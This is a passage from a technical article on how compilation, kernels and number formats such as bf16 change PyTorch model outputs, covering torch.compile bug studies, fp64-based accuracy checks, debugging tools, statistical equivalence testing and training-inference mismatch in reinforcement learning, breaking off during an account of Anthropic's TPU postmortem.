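| Accuracy on AIME'24, in percentage points | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| Accuracy on MATH500, in percentage points | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Answer length on AIME'24, in tokens | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| Answer length on MATH500, in tokens | 2,774 | 2,090 | 139 |

The 9.15-point variation in accuracy is an extreme case. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points. In the other 16-bit results for reasoning models on this benchmark, accuracy varied by 4.6 to 6 points. It varied by less than 2 points for models that answer without long reasoning.

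Cooper and colleagues later compared three GPU types. In bf16, between 31 and 100 per cent of answers differed between at least two of them, depending on the model and benchmark. Calculating in fp32 reduced this to 0.51 per cent or less. They also found that the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 includes the current date, so runs on different days start from different prompts. Even without rounding differences, this could make 37.6 per cent of answers differ.

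Rounding errors change a token under the same condition whatever their cause, so compilation should also make generated texts diverge where the top two logits are nearly equal, and much more often in bf16 than in fp32. The rates from these experiments don't carry over to compilation, because the rate there depends on how far the particular compiled kernels move the top two logits, which none of the experiments measured.

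### Experiments on compilation and kernels

In *ProCerDCL*, Li and colleagues compared image classifiers before and after compilation. They took 20 test images for each of 21 tasks, added random noise to each image thousands of times, and counted how often the compiled and original models chose different labels. They tested two compilers, Inductor with max-autotune and NVIDIA's TensorRT, which gave 840 combinations of image and compiler.

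For 817 of these combinations, the results were enough to conclude that compilation changed the label of at most one noisy copy in 1,000. Four combinations exceeded that limit, and 19 were inconclusive. For the median task, Inductor changed about four labels in 10,000, and TensorRT changed fewer than one in 10,000.

Ordinary images should give lower rates, because the noise pushed some copies close to the boundary between two classes. A ResNet-18 compiled with Inductor gave the same label as the original on all 1,000 test images without noise.

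*DFIP* (2026) compared eager and compiled runs of a model that picks one of several categories. In each round of 128 requests, compilation changed probabilities by up to 0.022 but did not change any of the model's choices. This is reassuring for single decisions, but 128 requests are too few to detect a change in one of every 1,000 choices. If token choices changed at that rate during text generation, most 1,000-token answers would be different.

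Pape and colleagues turned off CUDA graphs in some of their tests of serving programs, which ran in fp16 with a batch size of 1. Accuracy often stayed the same, but on GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions, it changed by up to 1.52 points, or a net three answers. A CUDA graph that replays the same deterministic kernels on the same data produces the same outputs, so turning graphs off probably changed other parts of the computation too. In vLLM, for example, `enforce_eager`, the usual setting for turning off CUDA graphs, also turns off torch.compile.

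Verma switched only the attention kernels in vLLM, from FlashAttention to FlashInfer, and gave each model 256 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The generated text changed on 52 to 55 per cent of the problems for Qwen3-8B, 39 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and 43 per cent for Mistral-7B. Repeated runs of Qwen3-8B with the same kernels differed on less than 1 per cent. torch.compile can replace kernels throughout a model, so it could plausibly change as many texts, but none of these experiments tests it on long bf16 answers.

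### Changed wording and changed scores

Two generated texts can differ and both be correct. Both continuations in the Thinking Machines Lab experiment are correct, because Feynman was born in Queens, which is part of New York City. Similarly, a mathematics benchmark usually checks only the final answer, and a model can reach the same answer through different reasoning steps.

Across the 12 bf16 configurations, more than 90 per cent of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's MATH500 answers diverged at some point, compared with 2.2 per cent in fp32. The standard deviation of its bf16 accuracy was still only about 1 point. In Verma's test with enough tokens for complete answers, switching attention kernels changed Qwen3-8B's text on 141 of the 256 problems but raised the number of correct answers only from 231 to 237. A net gain of six on one small set of problems doesn't show that one kernel is better.

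Accuracy can also stay steady while individual answers change, because changes from right to wrong are offset by changes from wrong to right. If ten GPQA answers become wrong and nine become right, 19 answers have changed, but accuracy falls by only 0.5 points. Pape and colleagues found that the share of answers on which two serving programs disagreed was often larger than the difference in their accuracy. Counting the changes in each direction reveals differences that a comparison of average accuracy misses.

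The largest gaps in that study came from settings, not rounding. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.47 per cent on GSM8K with Hugging Face's library and 61.87 per cent with Ollama, a program for running models locally. Ollama added an extra token to the start of the prompt and penalised repeated words by default. Removing the token raised accuracy by 7.35 points, and removing the penalty raised it by 11.67. The numerical optimisations that Pape and colleagues tested, including CUDA graphs, did not consistently raise or lower accuracy.

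Averaging over many sampled answers makes a score less sensitive to individual changes. Across six configurations, the average accuracy of the same DeepSeek model on AIME'24 in bf16 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points with 16 samples per problem and 0.37 points with 64. Yuan and colleagues attribute most of this spread to numerical precision. But with 64 samples the standard deviation in fp32 was larger, at 0.74 points, so much of the remaining spread is probably sampling noise.

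## Compiler bugs, and how to tell them from rounding

Rounding alone can change a label or a generated text, and so can a compiler bug. No single test determines which of the two caused a given change.

### What 116 confirmed bugs looked like

Li and colleagues drew the 116 silent bugs in their study from 2,542 closed reports on PyTorch's issue tracker that mention torch.compile, from April 2023 to April 2025. Only 253 of these described a wrong output from the compiler. From those, they removed 93 that PyTorch's developers had not confirmed, in some cases because the developers considered the behaviour normal. They also removed 34 duplicates and 10 reports without a clear cause.

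| Where the bug arose | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Operators: rewriting them into simpler ones (21), generating code for them (23) | 44 | 37.9% |
| Memory: in-place operations (25), layout of arrays (14) | 39 | 33.6% |
| Graphs: capturing the program (18), reusing an earlier graph (5) | 23 | 19.8% |
| Compiler settings (5), precision (3), outside libraries (2) | 10 | 8.6% |

Rounding played a part in at most 27 of these 116 bugs, or fewer than a quarter. That count includes the 13 numerical bugs among the 23 in code generation, the precision and settings bugs, and six rewriting bugs that the study attributes to numerical instability or overzealous optimisation. In most of the others, the compiled program did something different from the original, such as leaving out an operation or changing the wrong array.

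One of the graph bugs affected a model that stores the numbers 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 and a counter. Each call increases the counter and returns the next number. Six calls to the compiled model returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5. TorchDynamo reuses a compiled graph only if certain conditions, called guards, hold. Here the guards did not check the counter, so the last two calls reused an outdated graph. The effect resembles a frozen value in a CUDA graph, but this bug does not require a CUDA graph.

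The polygamma bug is much closer to a rounding difference. The polygamma functions are the digamma function and its derivatives, and PyTorch has a dedicated routine for the first derivative, called trigamma. Inductor's C++ code for CPUs had a special case for digamma but none for trigamma, so it computed trigamma with the general polygamma routine, which is less stable and gave larger errors. The developers fixed the bug by adding the missing case.

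PyTorch's developers also treated some settings that change only the rounding as bugs. Inductor used to compile C++ code with GCC's `-funsafe-math-optimizations` option, which lets the compiler rearrange arithmetic in ways that eager execution does not. But the developers defend Inductor's removal of bf16 conversions, which also changes the rounding. The difference is that removing conversions usually makes a result more accurate, while the GCC option made some results unstable. A softmax that overflows because of a fused multiply-add is harder to classify, since every instruction in it rounds correctly.

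The study's most serious example is OLMo, an open language model. Li and colleagues say that a torch.compile bug caused its training run to fail to converge. The bug report they cite, titled "OLMo in-loop evals change with torch.compile() in 2.7.0", makes a weaker claim, that scores changed in the tests run during training. The example is good evidence that a compiler bug affected a large training run, but not of how much damage it did.

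### Why automatic tests miss most of them

Li and colleagues also measured how well existing tools find such bugs. They chose 77 of the 116 that they could reproduce on ordinary hardware and ran five tools that generate test programs for compilers. A tool counted as finding a bug if one of its tests failed before the developers' fix and passed afterwards.

| Type of bug | In the benchmark | Found by at least one tool |
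|---|---|---|
| Operators | 33 | 17 |
| Memory | 22 | 6 |
| Graphs | 15 | 0 |
| Other | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 77 | 26 (33.8%) |

The two best tools, NeuRI and WhiteFox, found 12 bugs each. Most of the tools string together mathematical operators, compile the result and compare a single output with the eager output. This can catch an operator with a wrong formula, but it can't catch the counter bug, whose first four outputs are correct. These tools also rarely generate the ordinary Python code that TorchDynamo has to interpret around a model.

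The team then built its own tool, AlignGuard, in which a language model reads old bug reports and alters PyTorch's existing tests to resemble them. It found 23 new bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them, gave 14 high priority and had fixed 10 when the study appeared. Twelve of the 23 concerned memory. In one, the program doubles an array x, joins it to another array, swaps the first two columns of the joined array and adds x to them:

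| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| x after doubling | 0, 2 | 4, 6 |
| Correct result | 2, 2 | 10, 10 |
| Compiled result | 4, 0 | 12, 8 |

The compiled numbers are what the program would return if it had also swapped the columns of x. All the values are small whole numbers, which even bf16 represents exactly, so rounding can't explain the difference.

*Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (Ge, Qian and colleagues, 2026) focuses on bugs that depend on earlier calls. In one PyTorch case, a program calls a compiled function that adds 6 and 3, and gets 9. It then calls a function with the same structure that multiplies them, and gets 9 again instead of 18. In another, a compiled model keeps using its old weights after the program loads new ones. In a third, the output is right but the gradients are missing, so a test that checks only outputs would miss the bug.

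The testing tool RONDO runs each call three ways: uncompiled, compiled from a fresh start, and compiled after a series of earlier calls. If only the last result is wrong, and clearing the compiler's stored state corrects it, that state caused the error. RONDO found 117 bugs in PyTorch, JAX and two other libraries, and 35 of them appeared only after earlier calls. If a compiled model starts giving wrong outputs after a while, users can run the same test by hand by calling `torch._dynamo.reset()` and repeating the failing call with the same weights and inputs. In a deterministic program, rounding does not depend on earlier calls, so the reset should not change it unless the compiler then generates different kernels.

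### An fp64 run as the reference

Each program should give the same results on repeated runs before it is compared with another. Random operations such as dropout have to be off or matched, and two eager runs should give the same bits. PyTorch's benchmark checks compare the two eager runs directly. PyTorch's *[CI] Do not compare two eager run results against fp64 result* explains that comparing them against an fp64 result may hide nondeterminism. Since version 2.10, PyTorch's deterministic setting also covers torch.compile. According to PyTorch (2026), two compilations with this setting perform exactly the same operations.

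The next step is to convert the weights and inputs to fp64, which changes none of their values, and run the eager model again to get a nearly exact answer. PyTorch's checks then calculate the root-mean-square errors of the eager and compiled outputs against this fp64 answer. The compiled output passes if its error is at most a few times the eager error, plus a small allowance that depends on the tolerance.

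For the cosine of log₂(3) in bf16, the rule gives the right verdict:

| | Result | Error against fp64 |
|---|---|---|
| fp64 | −0.0141657 | |
| Eager | −0.0151367 | 0.00097 |
| Compiled | −0.0141602 | 0.0000055 |

Most direct comparisons with the eager output would reject the compiled result, but it passes here because its error is about 175 times smaller.

How many times larger the compiled error may be depends on the array. The unit tests for PyTorch 2.6, in Debian's *test_utils.py*, show roughly where the limits lie. They set the eager error to 1 and try several compiled errors:

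| Array | Compiled error that passes | Compiled error that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 numbers, usual limit | 2 | 4 |
| 100 numbers, looser limit | 4 | 6 |
| One number, usual limit | 2 | 7 |
| One number, looser limit | 7 | 20 |

PyTorch's developers added the looser limits after failures such as one in the image classifier mobilenetv3_large_100. For a single number in its output, the compiled error was 0.298 and the eager error 0.052, a ratio of 5.7 where the limit was about 3. The developers attribute this to noise, which can be high in such a small array, and some arithmetic supports this explanation. If the eager and compiled errors for a single number both come from the same normal distribution, the compiled error will be more than three times the eager one about 20 per cent of the time, and more than 5.7 times about 11 per cent of the time, because the eager result happens to land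 close to the exact answer. With 100 independent errors, a threefold ratio would almost never happen by chance.

### Failures without a bug, and bugs that pass

A correct program can also fail the fp64 check at an ill-conditioned operation, meaning one that greatly magnifies small changes in its input. The digamma function near −1 is an example. Suppose the exact arctangent that a program passes to it is −1 + 1.1 × 2⁻²⁴:

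| | Arctangent | Digamma | Error in digamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | −1 + 1.1 × 2⁻²⁴ | −15.3 million | |
| Eager | −1 + 2⁻²⁴ | −16.8 million | 1.5 million |
| Compiled | −1 + 2⁻²³ | −8.4 million | 6.9 million |

Both arctangents are within one ulp of the exact value, well inside the documented limit of 2 ulps, but the compiled result has 4.5 times the eager error and fails. Testing many inputs helps because two equally accurate programs should each be more accurate about half the time, whereas with a bug, the eager program will usually be more accurate.

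A real bug can pass because the check averages over the whole array. Suppose an output has a million numbers, the typical eager error is 0.001, and a compiler bug changes one number by 1. The compiled root-mean-square error is then √(0.001² + 1/1,000,000), or about 0.0014. That is only 1.4 times the eager error, so the output passes even though one number is off by a thousand times the usual amount. Checking the largest error as well would reveal the bug. Averaging is still useful because a single value near zero can fail an element-by-element tolerance when nothing is wrong. Yang's *Misc accuracy improvements on minifier* adds a test to demonstrate that the root-mean-square error works better than separate absolute and relative tolerances.

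NaNs are another gap in the accuracy test. While investigating a failure in the image model vision_maskrcnn, a developer found that the eager and compiled errors were both NaN. PyTorch's *pass acc test if ref is NaN* changed the check to count this as a pass. This is sensible for a test of agreement, but such a pass is not evidence that the compiler is correct.

The fp64 run also shares any bug in the uncompiled program. In the forum thread *Model only converges when wrapped in `torch.compile`*, a user's model learned properly only when compiled. The uncompiled model used TorchScript, an older PyTorch compiler, which produced the wrong gradients, and torch.compile had probably bypassed it. An fp64 reference that went through TorchScript could have had the same fault, in which case the compiled model would have failed the comparison even though it was correct.

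Compiling the model in fp64 as well, and comparing it with eager fp64, avoids many of these difficulties. Moving from fp32 to fp64 makes rounding errors about 537 million times smaller, so a difference caused by rounding should almost vanish, while the swapped columns would still be off by exactly 2. If a large difference remains in fp64, a bug is very likely unless the calculation is extremely ill-conditioned. A difference that vanishes is less conclusive, because Inductor may generate different kernels for fp64 and avoid a bug that affects only fp16 or bf16. An unstable formula such as the one for polygamma would probably also look like rounding in this test.

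### Switching on one stage at a time

The next step is to find which stage of the compiler introduces the difference, whatever its size. torch.compile can run with only some of its stages active. The order below starts with graph capture alone and adds the other stages one by one.

| Setting | What it adds | Typical bugs that first appear |
|---|---|---|
| `eager` backend | Graph capture by TorchDynamo | Lost Python logic, wrongly reused graphs |
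| `aot_eager` backend | Backward pass, replacement of in-place operations | Confusion between arrays that share memory |
| `aot_eager_decomp_partition` backend | Rewriting of operators into simpler ones | Wrong or unstable formulas |
| Inductor, default mode | Fusion and generated kernels | Wrong code or memory layout |
| Inductor, "reduce-overhead" mode | CUDA graphs | Frozen or overwritten values |

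The first two settings run PyTorch's original kernels, so if those kernels are deterministic, the outputs should normally match plain eager execution bit for bit, with no tolerance needed. Even a last-digit difference is worth explaining, though it need not be a bug, as the bf16 matrix product that lost its fp32 output under `aot_eager` shows. These settings produce so few rounding differences that they won't obscure a rare wrong branch or missing update.

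In one bug from the study, a user had used PyTorch's support for intercepting operations to replace every addition with a multiplication. For an input of 3, the model should have returned 3 × 3, or 9, but TorchDynamo missed the replacement and the compiled model returned 3 + 3, or 6. Running the `eager` backend would reproduce this error without generating any kernels.

From the third setting on, some rounding differences are normal. At the Inductor stage, turning on `emulate_precision_casts` can show which ones come from missing intermediate roundings, as it did for mobilenetv2_100. A mismatch that remains may be another kind of rounding difference, so it doesn't prove there is a bug.

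An IBM developer describes a complete investigation in *Debugging story*. IBM's text-summarising model gave identical outputs in eager mode and when compiled for fixed array sizes. When compiled for variable sizes, it started its summary correctly, then produced strings of unrelated words in several languages. This alone was evidence against rounding, because a language model that picks a different but nearly as likely token normally continues in fluent text.

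The developer followed PyTorch 2.0's troubleshooting guide. The `eager` and `aot_eager` backends both gave correct results, which suggested that the error was in Inductor. PyTorch's minifier, a tool that cuts a failing model down to a small example, crashed on the model. Print statements created graph breaks, and Inductor could not compile the model when there were too many. With fewer print statements, the developer traced the error to the part of the model that generates the text, the only part with variable sizes.

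IBM's code was private, so the developer tried to reproduce the error with PyTorch's own version of that layer, which worked. The two versions encoded the distance between words differently, and when the developer added IBM's method to the public layer, it failed too. The method creates a sequence of negative numbers, and Inductor had made an assumption about its size without adding the guard that would have forced a recompilation when the size changed. Finding and fixing the bug took a week and a half. The bug also shows a limit of testing by stages, since the fault appeared only with Inductor even though the generated arithmetic was not wrong in itself and the program was using it for the wrong size.

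### Finding the first operation that differs

Once users know the stage, they can look for the operation. DebugMode, a PyTorch tool, records every operation that runs and can attach a hash, a short code calculated from an array's numbers, to each input and output. It works for eager and compiled runs and also records Inductor's Triton kernels (Pawakapan and Yu, *DebugMode*). The user runs two versions of the model on the same input and compares the logs. According to PyTorch, the operation where the hashes stop matching is often the one that behaves differently.

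Fusion makes hashes harder to compare. The compiled log for cos(log₂(x)) contains a single fused kernel, so it has no separate hash for the logarithm to compare with the eager one. One harmless rounding difference can also change a hash and every hash after it. Hashes are therefore most useful for comparing versions that should match exactly, such as plain eager execution and the `aot_eager` backend, or two compiled runs on different machines. Between eager and Inductor, the first mismatch may be only a rounding difference, and the bug may come much later.

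PyTorch's CompilerBisector automates the stage-by-stage search. The user writes a function that compiles and runs the model and returns true if the output is acceptable. The bisector tries the backends in turn until the function returns false, then disables parts of that backend to find the cause. If the compiler applies a step many times, such as converting each operation for Inductor, the bisector uses binary search. It turns the step on for half of the operations, checks whether the error occurs, and halves the range again, so 1,000 operations take about ten runs.

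The bisector is only as reliable as the user's function. In the thread *Torch.compile _softmax in MultiheadAttention does not return same value as eager*, the function accepted only bitwise equality and left dropout on, so the bisector attributed a difference in random numbers to softmax. A better function would turn off dropout and compare both outputs with an fp64 reference, so that ordinary rounding passes.

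The minifier removes operations from the captured graph for as long as the error remains, which leaves a short program for a bug report. In *Torch.compile drops the performance of validation*, a respondent gives settings that run the minifier on either TorchDynamo's graph or the later graph from AOTAutograd. Yang's changes let users choose whether it compares with fp64, and whether it also checks integer and boolean outputs. The second option needs care, because a mismatch doesn't always mean that either program is wrong. For example, if a model returns whether x is greater than 0, and x is 0.0000001 in one program and −0.0000001 in the other, the two programs return opposite answers.

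### How often the two programs disagree

All of these methods test particular inputs, so a model that agrees with its reference on 100 inputs may still disagree on the next. If two programs disagree on 1 per cent of inputs, a test of 100 random inputs will find no disagreement about 37 per cent of the time. *ProCerDCL* (by a different Li et al. from the study of 116 bugs) presents a method for bounding the rate of disagreement.

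The user chooses a source of random inputs, such as noisy copies of one image, and a highest acceptable rate of disagreement, θ. *ProCerDCL* runs both models on one random input after another and records only whether they choose the same label. As it goes, it calculates a range that should contain the true rate, p, and stops with one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | When it is given |
|---|---|---|
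| Accept | p ≤ θ | The top of the range is at or below θ |
| Reject | p > θ + η | The bottom of the range is above θ + η |
| None | Not enough evidence | The test reaches its maximum number of inputs |

The margin η separates acceptance from rejection. Whatever the true rate, the probabilities of a wrong acceptance and of a wrong rejection are each at most δ, which is 1 per cent by default. These bounds hold only if the inputs are independent and both models are deterministic.

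Checking the evidence repeatedly increases the number of inputs needed for the guarantee. For θ = 0.001, a single check after about 4,600 inputs without any disagreement would justify acceptance, because 0.999 to the power 4,600 is about 1 per cent. But checking many times and stopping at the first favourable result gives more chances to be wrong. *ProCerDCL* therefore uses wider ranges that stay valid at every check, and needed about 12,400 inputs even in its easiest cases. The median across the 840 combinations of image and compiler was 13,312 inputs, and each input requires running both models. An earlier method, Provero, used 3.6 to 4.2 times as many inputs as *ProCerDCL* on a related task, with a weaker guarantee.

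Each of the 817 acceptances in that experiment has a 1 per cent risk of being wrong, so the guarantee allows for about eight mistakes in the 840 tests. The error rate is probably much lower. When the team simulated 10,000 tests with known rates outside the margin, the method gave no wrong verdicts.

With a stricter limit of θ = 0.0001, the result depended heavily on how much noise was added to the images. *ProCerDCL* accepted only one of 50 images for a ResNet-18 compiled with Inductor, after an average of 2 million noisy copies per image. With half as much noise, it accepted all 50, after an average of 130,000 copies per image.

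To test whether the method can detect a bug, the team altered the weights of one layer in the compiled ResNet-18, as if the compiler had miscalculated a constant. They tested 30 images with θ = 0.001 and counted how often the altered model changed an image's label while the original model kept it.

| Change in the weights | Changed labels on 1,000 ordinary images | Disagreements per 10,000 noisy copies | Accept / none / reject |
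|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.5 | 30 / 0 / 0 |
| 2% | 0 | 3.8 | 26 / 4 / 0 |
| 20% | 1 | 21 | 9 / 5 / 16 |
| 120% | 18 | 380 | 7 / 0 / 23 |

A test on ordinary images would almost certainly miss the 20 per cent fault, which *ProCerDCL* rejected on more than half of the images. The 2 per cent fault passed on most of them because it added only 1.3 disagreements per 10,000, about half as many as compilation caused without any fault. To catch it, the user would have to measure the rate that rounding alone produces, on a build known to be correct, and then set θ only slightly above it, at about 0.0003. A rejection shows only that two programs disagree too often, which rounding can also cause.

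*ProCerDCL* also tested two real bugs in Torch-TensorRT, which compiles PyTorch models with NVIDIA's TensorRT. One bug replaced smooth interpolation between pixels with the nearest pixel. It changed 52 of 10,000 predictions on ordinary images of handwritten digits. *ProCerDCL* rejected the faulty program on all 30 images it tested, after a median of about 1,000 noisy copies. With the bug fixed, it accepted the program on all 30.

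The other bug corrupted an attention layer in an fp16 image model and changed 1,942 of 10,000 ordinary predictions. *ProCerDCL* rejected the compiled model on 21 images, gave no verdict on six and accepted it on three. The rate of disagreement ranged from 0 to 99 per cent depending on the image, so testing only the three accepted images would have missed the bug.

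## What the differences mean for tested and deployed models

A company may test a model in eager PyTorch and then serve it compiled, or test one compiled build and serve another. A build here means the weights and everything else that affects the arithmetic, including the model's code, the compiler and its settings, the GPU and the batch sizes. When two builds round differently, a test of one is only indirect evidence about the other. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the tester measured an average score, recorded a particular answer or proved a guarantee.

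### Average scores, rare failures and single answers

Suppose two builds of a model answer the same N questions and a grader marks each answer right or wrong. If b answers change from wrong to right and c change from right to wrong, accuracy changes by (b − c)/N, with a standard error of roughly √(b + c)/N.

If two builds of a model answer the same 1,000 questions, and the second gains 22 right answers and loses 18, its accuracy is 0.4 points higher, with a standard error of 0.63 points. If a tester instead treated the two accuracies, both near 70 per cent, as separate samples, the standard error would be about 2 points. Counting the answers that changed between builds therefore gives a standard error about a third as large.

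Average scores have mostly held up well. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, ran a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, in three formats and sampled 32 answers to each question:

| Format | AMC23 score | AIME'24 score |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 62.35 | 29.90 |
| fp16 | 63.10 | 30.94 |
| fp32 | 62.42 | 28.44 |

The AIME'24 scores span 2.5 points, but with 30 problems, sampling alone gives the difference between two scores a standard error of up to about 2 points. The most precise format also has the lowest score, which suggests that the differences are noise.

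Differences between builds matter more when failures are rare. If a build gives no harmful answer to 3,000 randomly chosen prompts, its true failure rate is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If a second build gets a different verdict on at most 0.1 per cent of such prompts, its failure rate is below 0.2 per cent, which is still a useful limit but twice as high. If nobody has measured how often the verdicts differ, the test of the first build sets no limit for the second. Prompts found by searching for failures are a harder case, because a search often stops at a prompt that only just causes a failure, and a small numerical change can prevent it.

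Rounding changes that average out over many answers can still alter a single recorded answer. With greedy decoding, that answer is certain to stay the same when the model is compiled or run differently only if the gap between the top two logits is larger than the rounding changes at every token. A tester who stores the smallest gap in each answer can see which answers most need to be rerun.

### Two engines for one model

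Reinforcement learning compares two builds of the same weights at every training step, so it has produced most of the evidence on how much such differences can matter. A language model generates answers, a program scores them, and training raises the probability of the answers that scored well. An inference engine such as vLLM runs the model to generate the answers quickly. A separate training engine, such as PyTorch's FSDP, which splits a model across GPUs, then recalculates the probability of every token to compute gradients.

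Let μ(y|x) be the probability that the inference engine gives answer y to prompt x, and π(y|x) the probability from the training engine. The importance ratio is

ρ = π(y|x) / μ(y|x)

If both engines produced the same bits, ρ would be exactly 1. But they use different kernels, batch shapes and ways of dividing the model among GPUs, so their logits differ slightly, and so do their probabilities. In the earlier example of two bf16 answers that diverged, the token "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent in one run and 46.64 per cent in the other. If the first number came from the inference engine and the second from the training engine, the ratio for that token would be 0.94.

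The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm of ρ is the sum of the tokens' differences in log-probability. If these differences are independent and typically about 0.01 in either direction, their sum over 10,000 tokens is typically about 1 or −1, which makes ρ about 2.7 or 0.37.

A ratio other than 1 biases training. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens with rewards of 1 and 0, and the training engine gives each a probability of 50 per cent. The gradient of the first token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the correct average update to that logit is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the inference engine picks the first token 52 per cent of the time, the average update is 0.52 × 0.5 = 0.26. Multiplying the update by the ratio, 0.50/0.52, brings the average back to 0.25.

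This correction is called importance sampling. A few huge ratios can make it erratic, so many programs cap the ratio ρ at a constant C by using min(ρ, C), which introduces a little bias. The ratio can also differ from 1 because the weights have changed since the model wrote the answer. The documentation of verl, a reinforcement learning library, treats outdated weights and different implementations of the same weights as separate causes.

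### Collapsed training runs

In August 2025, Yao, Liu and colleagues loaded the same Qwen2.5-32B weights into vLLM and FSDP and found tokens that one engine gave a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0. Ordinary rounding alone is unlikely to explain this. For a token's probability to fall from 99 per cent to 1 per cent, its logit must drop by about 9.2 relative to the others, and in most of the bf16 comparisons described earlier, logits differed by a few tenths.

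Part of the gap came from how vLLM reported probabilities, not from rounding. vLLM could not directly return the probabilities it had sampled from, after its sampling settings had adjusted them. Yao's team patched it to return those probabilities and to calculate its last layer in fp32, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Training improved when they applied the capped ratio to each token.

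Yao, Liu and colleagues make more qualified claims in their later lecture slides, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* (2026). They report that the largest difference in probability was 1.0 for the 32B model but about 0.4 for a 0.5B model on school mathematics. It grew with the length of the answer and with the difference in how the two engines divided the model among GPUs. According to the slides, the mismatch may be negligible on simple tasks, and the correction did not always help when the differences were small.

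In October 2025, Qi and colleagues attributed the mismatch to bf16 and reported that using fp16 in both engines made it about 24 times smaller, measured over whole answers. They also trained the 1.5B model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, so a sound method should approach 100 per cent accuracy on them. Where the table gives two numbers, they come from two training frameworks, VeRL and Oat.

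| Format and correction | Best training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| bf16, none | 73% and 84% | Collapsed |
| bf16, capped ratio for each token | 82% and 88% | Collapsed |
| bf16, ratio for the whole answer, extreme answers dropped | 95% | Stable but slow |
| fp16, basic importance sampling | 99% | Stable |

*When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and Fu, 2025) introduced the whole-answer correction. Generating text in fp32 also stabilised bf16 training, but made generation nearly three times slower.

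Qi and colleagues also describe a "deployment gap". Importance sampling corrects the gradient, but it still tunes the weights for the training engine's arithmetic, while the deployed model runs on the inference engine. As evidence, they cite AIME 2024 scores of 34 per cent for the stable bf16 run and 39 per cent for fp16 training. This comparison doesn't isolate the gap, because the bf16 run also learned more slowly. Scoring the same trained weights in both engines would be a better test.

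Higher precision on one side only can make matters worse. Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) describes a deliberately easy task, in which Qwen3-0.6B earns more reward for shorter answers. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ the results were:

| Training arithmetic | Inference arithmetic | Did the model learn the task? |
|---|---|---|
| fp32 | bf16 | No |
| fp32 | fp32 | Yes |
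| bf16, weights stored in fp32 | bf16 | Yes |
| bf16, weights stored in bf16 | bf16 | No |
| fp16 | fp16 | Yes |

The fourth row probably failed for another reason, since adding 0.000001 to a bf16 weight near 1 leaves it unchanged. Hugging Face traces the failure in the first row to clipping, a safeguard in many training algorithms. Once a token's ratio has moved past a limit in the direction that training is pushing it, the algorithm ignores the token, on the assumption that the model has already changed enough. For example, if a real change in the model raises a token's log-probability by 0.11, the ratio is 1.12, which is within a limit of 1.2. Adding the precision gap of 0.076 that Hugging Face measured raises the ratio to about 1.204, so the algorithm ignores the token. With a learning rate ten times higher, the model learned the task despite the mismatch.

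Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Precision* that precision does not fully explain the problem. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base, accuracy collapsed after about 300 steps, and the mismatch began to grow at around the same time. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth kept the mismatch small with the same number formats and kernels, so its size must depend on how training has changed the weights. Switching to fp16 did not prevent collapse in their tests. Of the corrections they tried, only capping the ratio for each token prevented it, a method that failed for Qi and colleagues. The two teams used different models and data, so neither ranking of the corrections is likely to apply generally. Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to start halving the learning rate after answers suddenly become longer.

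Their result leaves open whether the mismatch causes the collapse or only accompanies it. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests this with VeXact, an inference engine that matches the training engine bit for bit. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, once with vLLM and once with VeXact:

| | vLLM at its peak | vLLM after its decline | VeXact |
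|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.574 | 0.255 | 0.753 |
| AIME 2024 score | 0.293 | 0.067 | 0.534 |

The decline with vLLM began after step 280. This result is the strongest evidence that the mismatch can cause a collapse by itself, and vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* also reports higher reward when training and inference match bit for bit. The result is compatible with the finding about learning rates, because smaller updates may keep the model away from weights where the mismatch grows. Exact agreement may not be necessary. In further tests on a 1.7B model, capping each token's ratio and rejecting answers with a large total mismatch gave nearly the same results as VeXact.

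In *IsoExec*, Jiang (2026) removed the mismatch from the parts of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B that his system covers. Each step took 25 per cent longer, and he saw no meaningful gain in reward over 50 steps. Fifty steps may be too few, since the other collapses began at around step 300, but the timing varies. Jiang cites a run by Fireworks, a company that hosts AI models, in which GLM-5.2 collapsed at around step 20 after clipping had discarded about 45 per cent of the tokens, while a run with matching bits stayed stable.

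None of these experiments isolates the effect of torch.compile or CUDA graphs, because the two engines differ in many other ways. The experiments also involve a feedback loop, in which each biased update changes the weights used to generate the next answers. A finished model has no such loop, so compiling it should not cause this kind of collapse.

### Anthropic's production incident

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults that had degraded its model Claude since August. One sent requests to the wrong servers. Another was a misconfiguration that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, in code that XLA compiled for Google's TPU chips, involved both a precision mismatch and a compiler bug.

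In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that when Claude was set to pick the most probable token every time, the TPU program occasionally dropped that token. The program calculated probabilities in bf16, but XLA ran some of the operations in fp32, which its `xla_allow_excess_precision` setting allows by default. As a result, operations that should have agreed on the largest probability were comparing different numbers. For example, 0.5002 and 0.4995 both round to 0.5 in bf16, so they are tied in bf16 but not in fp32. The engineers added a workaround.

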